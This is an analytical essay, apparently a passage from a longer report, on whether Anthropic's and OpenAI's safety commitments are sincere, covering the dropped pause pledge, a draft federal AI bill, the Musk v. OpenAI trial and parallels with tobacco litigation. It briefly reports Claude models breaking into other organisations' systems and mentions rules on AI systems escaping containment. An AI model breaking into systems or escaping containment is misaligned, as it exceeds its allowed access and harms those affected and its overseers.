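The policy that replaced the pledge resembles a compromise in some respects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in the second part of his *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits it with stronger protection against insiders and points at which the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop a big advance. He still calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change any of it at any time.

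Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, argued for the change. He had publicly defended frequent revision 14 months earlier, as we would expect if his disagreement was honest. But in 2024 he defended specific commitments as useful first drafts, and by 2026 he considered them a mistake. His view had shifted in a direction that suited his employer, though he may have had good reasons.

An innocent motive does not excuse a company for breaking a safety commitment. In the first part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for its openness but said it had broken promises people relied on and made future agreements between labs harder. A commenter on the post thought the old policy had been unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should still answer for breaking its word.

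### OpenAI's deleted "safely"

A company that wanted to look safer than it was would keep the word "safely" in its mission statement and weaken the duties behind it. OpenAI did nearly the opposite when it removed the word from the mission statement in its tax return for 2024, so the deletion doesn't fit deliberate safety-washing, although critics treated it as a sign of bad faith.

The timing of OpenAI's change to a tax form fits a compromise with the investors it was raising money from that year. The disclosure does not fit a compromise, because leaders making a principled trade-off would have had reason to explain it first, and OpenAI did not announce the change or explain it until a scholar had noticed.

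OpenAI deleted the adverb from its tax return only two years after adding it, and it is hard to say who gained from the deletion. No internal discussion of the wording has become public, so the change may have been an ordinary redraft by lawyers. The outdated clause about financial return fits drift or washing better than the deletion does.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive and a critic of the company exchanged lists of evidence. The exchange began on 16 October, when Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to a few congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress.

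Under the draft bill, independent evaluators would certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, users and the public. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim did find that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, including through rules on company security and on AI systems that escape their containment.

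Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the section on state law. He also said that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He listed nine things the company had done in the past year. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the list and Amodei's reply.

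Four of Calvin's items concerned speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy use of computing power to accelerate research. Two more concerned Anthropic's policies. It had dropped its pledge to pause and written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on the models it uses internally.

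Calvin's other three items were things Anthropic had said or proposed. It told Congress that Claude's break-ins at other organisations were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later withdrew the claim. It also said that "you can't do safety from second place". The last item was the draft bill.

Amodei answered on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had lost Anthropic money or influence: supporting California's SB 53, strict biological safeguards, delaying Mythos, an essay on AI policy, the dispute with the Pentagon, supporting chip export controls, refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, detailed safety reports, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He called the speed items ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He conceded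 that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence on Amodei's list under the costly-signal model, because it put a contract and the government's goodwill at risk for an uncertain benefit. The biological safeguards are good evidence too. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Few members of the public notice such filters, so *B* is small, although the company also benefits by avoiding blame for an attack.

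The Mythos delay set Anthropic back considerably if Amodei is right that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic had models of that class in February but did not release one generally until June. But announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises its power. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly argued for withholding GPT-2 when he was at OpenAI in 2019. This could mean that he has been cautious for years or that he learned early how effective caution is as marketing.

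Other items on Amodei's list reveal less, because an insincere company might have done the same. Publishing the essay required little sacrifice. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, and Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the former White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of lobbying for exactly that purpose. Amodei denied it. Refusing Chinese customers gives up revenue, but it may also keep Chinese companies from training models on Claude's output as easily. The stock gift was a real sacrifice, but it shows generosity more than caution because it does not delay any model.

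Most items on Calvin's list are no more useful for telling sincere companies from insincere ones. Any company trying to stay at the frontier would buy computing power and design chips, whatever its motives. These items are evidence about whether Anthropic's strategy is dangerous. The remark about second place is slight evidence against safety-washing, because Anthropic said publicly what its conduct already implied.

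The letter to Congress and the draft bill are more serious because both concern what Anthropic told the people who might regulate it, and both favoured the company. The bill is also a rare chance to compare private requests with public positions. Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and its critics thought this draft fell far short of one.

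The draft still fits more than one explanation. Hashim attributed it to Anthropic's desire to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. Officials had punished Anthropic that year for refusing their terms, so its fear of government abuse had a basis. Mowshowitz took that danger seriously but thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests first. He did not consider any of Amodei's nine decisions a scheme, and suspected that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them.

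Counting the items would not settle the question, because both men chose their examples from thousands of decisions. A harder problem for the model comes from Amodei's argument that the race to the top works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. If he believes this, he thinks a long pause would harm safety, so *v* for that act is negative. A sincere Anthropic would then refuse to pause for roughly as long as an insincere one, so critics could not use a pause, the sacrifice they most want to see, to distinguish the two.

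Shorter delays are still somewhat informative. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. If the original date was firm, the delay was a real sacrifice. But only Anthropic knows when training would otherwise have begun, and OpenAI had also interrupted its training that autumn, which reduced the risk of falling behind.

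### Judging safety without an agreed yardstick

One objection to drawing these distinctions at all is that there is no agreed measure of safety, and Anthropic's own experience supports it. When Anthropic reviewed its scaling policy, it found that the policy had not produced agreement about how much risk its models posed. Mowshowitz adds that the level of risk was especially unclear in biology.

Mowshowitz's verdict on Anthropic also depends on how hard the safety problem turns out to be, so the same record of conduct is compatible with different judgements. He thinks the company looks good if careful operations and real concern for safety are enough to solve the problem. If the problem is much harder than that, he expects things to go badly whichever lab is in front.

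But critics can check whether a company kept its word without knowing what makes AI safe. Anyone could see that Anthropic had promised tests for early warning signs and had not published them, whether or not the tests would have helped. The objection is also no defense for a company that tells Congress something it later has to withdraw.

A company can also be judged by its own stated beliefs. Anthropic's 2026 policy lists what the company would do alone and what it thinks every developer should have to do. Mowshowitz notes that the second list describes what would keep the world safe across the industry, so if Anthropic does less, it falls short by its own standard. Anthropic could answer that the rules work only if everyone follows them. That is a fair reply for a rule that would make it lose its lead, but much less so for a rule about securing its computers.

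When even the company's beliefs are vague, it can say in advance what would change them. In his November post, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is hard to reconcile with the February argument that stopping alone could leave the world less safe. The promise also depends on what Anthropic's leaders will believe, so outsiders could hold them to it only if the company first named the test results or accidents that would persuade them.

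## Does founders' sincerity make exposure harder or easier?

When a promise depends on what a company's leaders believe, anyone who accuses them of breaking it has to show what they believed. Sincere founders could make this harder, because people trust them and they leave no written evidence of bad faith. They could also make it easier, because they publish promises and hire people who take those promises seriously. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached a verdict in May 2026, is the fullest test so far. It made thousands of pages of private material public but produced no ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

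### Trust and self-deception

People who admire a founder tend to doubt her accusers, as Ben Cohen did when a journalist attacked The Body Shop. Sincerity also leaves accusers with less evidence, because managers who believe a product is safe won't write memos admitting it is dangerous, as managers who know of the danger might.

A founder may also have talked herself into believing something convenient. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. The strain of keeping the truth in mind while saying something else can give a liar away, but someone who believes the falsehood doesn't have that strain. Self-deceivers also risk less if they are found out, because people punish a deliberate lie more severely than an honest mistake. They may never have learned the truth,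 since people can deceive themselves by no longer looking for information once they like what they have found.

Critics of this theory answer that in most experiments people detect lies only slightly better than chance, so a liar would gain little by fooling himself and would then have to make decisions based on false beliefs. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that those experiments usually involve strangers with little at stake. Critics also argue that ordinary bias would produce the same behaviour even if self-deception had never helped anyone to deceive.

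Better evidence supports a narrower claim, that arguing for a position makes people believe it. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied international debating competitions where the organisers assigned sides at random. Debaters became more confident in the side they had to defend. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have spent years telling investors, recruits and officials that a careful company must stay at the frontier. They may be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether they believed this from the start or became convinced by arguing for it.

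### Critics who know the founders

Many of the people best able to judge the labs have personal or financial ties to them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, now her husband, works there and defended the company's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

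Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose safety index ranks Anthropic first. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in the same round.

These ties give people reasons to be lenient, but they do not show that anyone was. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work and its retreat from the pledge. Some of the people who read the company's policies most closely belong to the same circle as its founders, which helps them know which promises to check and whom to ask. However, if a researcher kept a complaint to herself because she hoped to work at the lab, or because her grant came from one of its investors, there would be almost no evidence of it.

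### Promises that critics can check

Written promises help critics most. In June 2025 two American watchdog groups, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a website that compares OpenAI's early statements with its later conduct. It covers the restructuring, the leaders' honesty, their outside investments and the company's safety practices. Most of the material was already public in news reports, court papers and OpenAI's own documents, and the site mainly collected it. It would be hard to build such a site about a company that had promised little. But critics chose what to include, and the site mostly cannot show why OpenAI changed.

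In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and its safety framework appeared to require extra safeguards for such models. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. The Midas Project could make the accusation because OpenAI had put the rule in writing, but OpenAI could dispute it because the wording was unclear.

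Critics who use a company's promises against it can become targets themselves. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's lawyers in the Musk case subpoenaed several of them, including The Midas Project and Encode AI. The Midas Project said the lawyers wanted its communications with journalists, congressional offices and former employees. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether a competitor was behind the criticism, and both groups denied that Musk funded them.

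A broad mission gives critics much less to check than a safety framework does. Almost any decision can be defended as benefiting humanity, including releasing a model, withholding it or raising billions to build the next one. The law on public benefit corporations does little to limit which decisions qualify. In Delaware, directors meet their duty to balance profit and purpose if their decision is informed and disinterested and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company such as Anthropic they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

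### Musk's claims

OpenAI's status as a charity gave outsiders another possible way to challenge it. Anyone who gives money to a charity for a stated purpose may object if the charity uses the money for something else, though courts often leave such complaints to the state's attorney general.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He said Altman and Brockman had funded valuable research with his donations and then moved the expertise into a business that made them rich.

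Three claims remained at the end of the trial, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of breach of charitable trust (using charitable money for something other than its purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). He accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, of helping them.

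Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the 2025 restructuring and supervise OpenAI from then on. Press accounts of the damages he sought range from "more than $100 billion" in the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* to $150 billion in The Free Press Journal. The money would have gone to OpenAI's non-profit, not to him.

In October 2025, OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to end the case without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). It argued that Musk had no right to sue because his cash donations to OpenAI had come through an intermediary. It also argued that even a direct donor could not have brought the claim, and that there was no charitable trust to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial anyway. She said the case was partly about whether a jury would believe the witnesses, a remark quoted in TechYes' *Highlights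 musk v altman openai* (2026).

OpenAI's motion had also attacked a fraud claim, but that claim was not among those left for the jury. To prove fraud, Musk would have needed to show that the founders did not intend to keep their promises when they made them. Under California law, a person who makes a promise honestly and breaks it later has not committed fraud, though he may have breached a contract or a trust. The jury therefore never had to decide whether the founders had been sincere.

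### What the trial made public

Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of sworn interviews with Altman, Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The founding emails and Brockman's journal became exhibits. Jurors heard that Altman and Musk had chosen a non-profit partly to claim the "moral high ground" over Google, which they hoped would attract researchers and public support. This is evidence that the choice was partly strategic, but it doesn't show that they were insincere about safety.

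The most damaging witnesses against Altman had worked with him on the mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that two of them, former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, doubted his truthfulness. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he was an honest person. Altman answered, "I believe so," then changed his answer to yes when Molo repeated the phrase. Molo then asked whether people Altman had done business with had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar. Altman said, "I have heard people say that."

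The trial also reflected badly on Musk. Evidence showed that he had agreed to the creation of a for-profit company, then decided not to invest after he failed to get control of it. Altman testified that Musk had wanted that control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk admitted that his own company, xAI, had partly trained its Grok models on output from OpenAI's models. Towards the end, Gonzalez Rogers called the entire trial "a giant irony".

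OpenAI's safety work received much less attention. When Molo asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Gonzalez Rogers answered that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The public therefore learned little about whether OpenAI's models were safe, though it did learn a lot about who wanted to own the company.

WIRED judged that the trial had tarnished the image of OpenAI and its leaders. That is a reporter's impression, and many people may have seen the trial only as a quarrel between two rich men. Investors were not put off for long. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the verdict, and six months later it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

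### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. WIRED's fuller quotation shows that her remark about dismissing "on the spot" referred to Musk's claims. Engadget reported it as a threat to dismiss an appeal, which a trial judge has no power to do.

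Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so counting back from August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he did not understand how far OpenAI had changed until 2023. OpenAI answered that he had been close enough to the company to know much earlier, and the evidence suggested that his doubts began before 2023.

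The jury decided little because the verdict form had jurors first determine, for each claim, whether Musk had sued in time, and skip the remaining questions if he had not. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the case, notes that jurors therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "a substantive one" because, he said, it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use them as a competitor. But the jury made no finding about Musk's motives. Headlines that described the verdict as clearing OpenAI also overstated it.

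A lab that announces each retreat from its mission is easier to criticise, but it also becomes safer from a lawsuit as the years pass. OpenAI announced its for-profit company in 2019 and publicly took Microsoft's first billion dollars that year, which helped start the time limit for Musk to sue. Musk complained that the judge had given a "free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years, but his own case suggests that acting openly can also protect a company.

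Trust in the founders can make this worse. A donor who believes them will probably accept their explanations for the first change, and perhaps the second, and when she stops believing them it may be too late. Musk is a poor example of such a donor, because by 2018 he had quarrelled with the other founders about control. An ordinary supporter with more faith in them and no lawyers would probably have waited even longer.

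### The unfinished appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. A party normally has to wait until the court has decided every claim, and the May trial had left out his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition, as well as OpenAI's counterclaims against him. On 19 May Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal immediately. As of mid-August, according to Mondaq, she had not granted one, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) incorrectly suggests that he had already appealed. The appeal that International Business Times reported that summer was in another case, about trade secrets.

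If the Ninth Circuit hears the case, it will probably consider only when Musk should have realised that OpenAI had changed, according to an analysis in DT Next. The jury's verdict may matter less there than it did in Oakland. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). Musk would have to persuade the court that the judge was wrong, and even if he won, the court might only send the case back for the questions that the jury skipped.

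The case could also end in a settlement. In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, as mediator and ordered both sides to send people with full authority to settle, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports. The talks are confidential, and a settlement could give Musk money or concessions without anyone deciding whether OpenAI honored its commitments to its donors.

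State officials had more success than Musk in holding OpenAI to its charitable status. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, but six months later he and his Delaware counterpart made OpenAI accept conditions on its restructuring, including that the non-profit have power over safety. The officials did not have to show that they had given money or that anyone had lied. Their agreement with OpenAI may have hurt Musk's case, since the judge, in Engadget's view, was deeply reluctant to undo public officials' work.

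### The tobacco papers

Litigation also opened the tobacco industry's files, with a very different result. In 1994 a paralegal's copies of papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson reached Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, who published studies of them with his colleagues. That year Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield, sued the main companies. They won access to tens of millions of pages, including some that the companies had tried to protect as confidential legal advice. The 1998 settlements required the companies to keep open to the public their documents, which researchers still use.

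The tobacco companies' internal papers showed what they knew about their products. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury but brought no perjury charges. It is very hard to prove that someone lied about a belief, even with files like these.

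The tobacco companies' deceit was easier to prove. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had defrauded the public for decades. She ordered them to publish corrections, but the companies appealed over the wording, and the corrections began to appear in newspapers and on television only in 2017. Before her ruling, an appeals court had stopped the government from recovering $280 billion in past profits.

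Brockman's journal and the founders' emails at OpenAI concern control, money and openness. Unlike the tobacco papers, they contain nothing like a scientist's warning that management buried. Such a warning may not exist, or Musk's lawyers may have had no reason to look for one in a lawsuit about donations. The closest equivalent to the tobacco papers would be a lab's internal test results for a model, alongside what it told the public about that model. No court has yet forced an AI developer to release a comparable archive.

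### Exposure without punishment

The cases suggest that founders' sincerity makes a gap between words and conduct easier to document, but harder to prove deceitful and harder to punish.

| Case | How the gap became public | Was deceit proved? | Penalty or forced change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco companies' denials | Leaks and lawsuits opened their files | Yes, in 2006 | Large settlements; corrections from 2017 |
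| OpenAI's exit agreements | Journalists published the terms | No; Altman denied knowing about them | OpenAI dropped the terms under public pressure |
| OpenAI's turn to profit, in Musk's lawsuit | Its own announcements, then trial exhibits | No ruling | None so far |
| OpenAI's 2025 restructuring | Its own published proposal | Officials did not need to prove it | The non-profit kept power over safety |
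| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Its own published policies | No | None |

Proving deceit took the longest, even in the tobacco case, where the companies had written down what they knew. The attorneys general got results from OpenAI sooner because their power depends on a charity's purpose, regardless of what its managers intended.

The evidence for the later stages is thin. Only one lawsuit has tested a lab's founding promises at trial, and the plaintiff was a rival who had accepted part of what he complained about. The time limit would have barred his claim even if Altman had been a fraud from the start, so the verdict is weak evidence about sincerity. A fair comparison would need a lab whose founders never meant their promises, and nobody has identified one with certainty. The record also includes only the gaps that someone has found, so if sincerity does protect labs from exposure, the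 clearest examples would be missing.

Lawmakers can make sincerity matter less, but they have not made it irrelevant. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which gives a sincere lab a defence that a lying one lacks. The exemption does not cover a developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. The attorney general can seek a fine for that breach without showing what anyone at the company believed, provided the framework is clear enough about what the company had to do.
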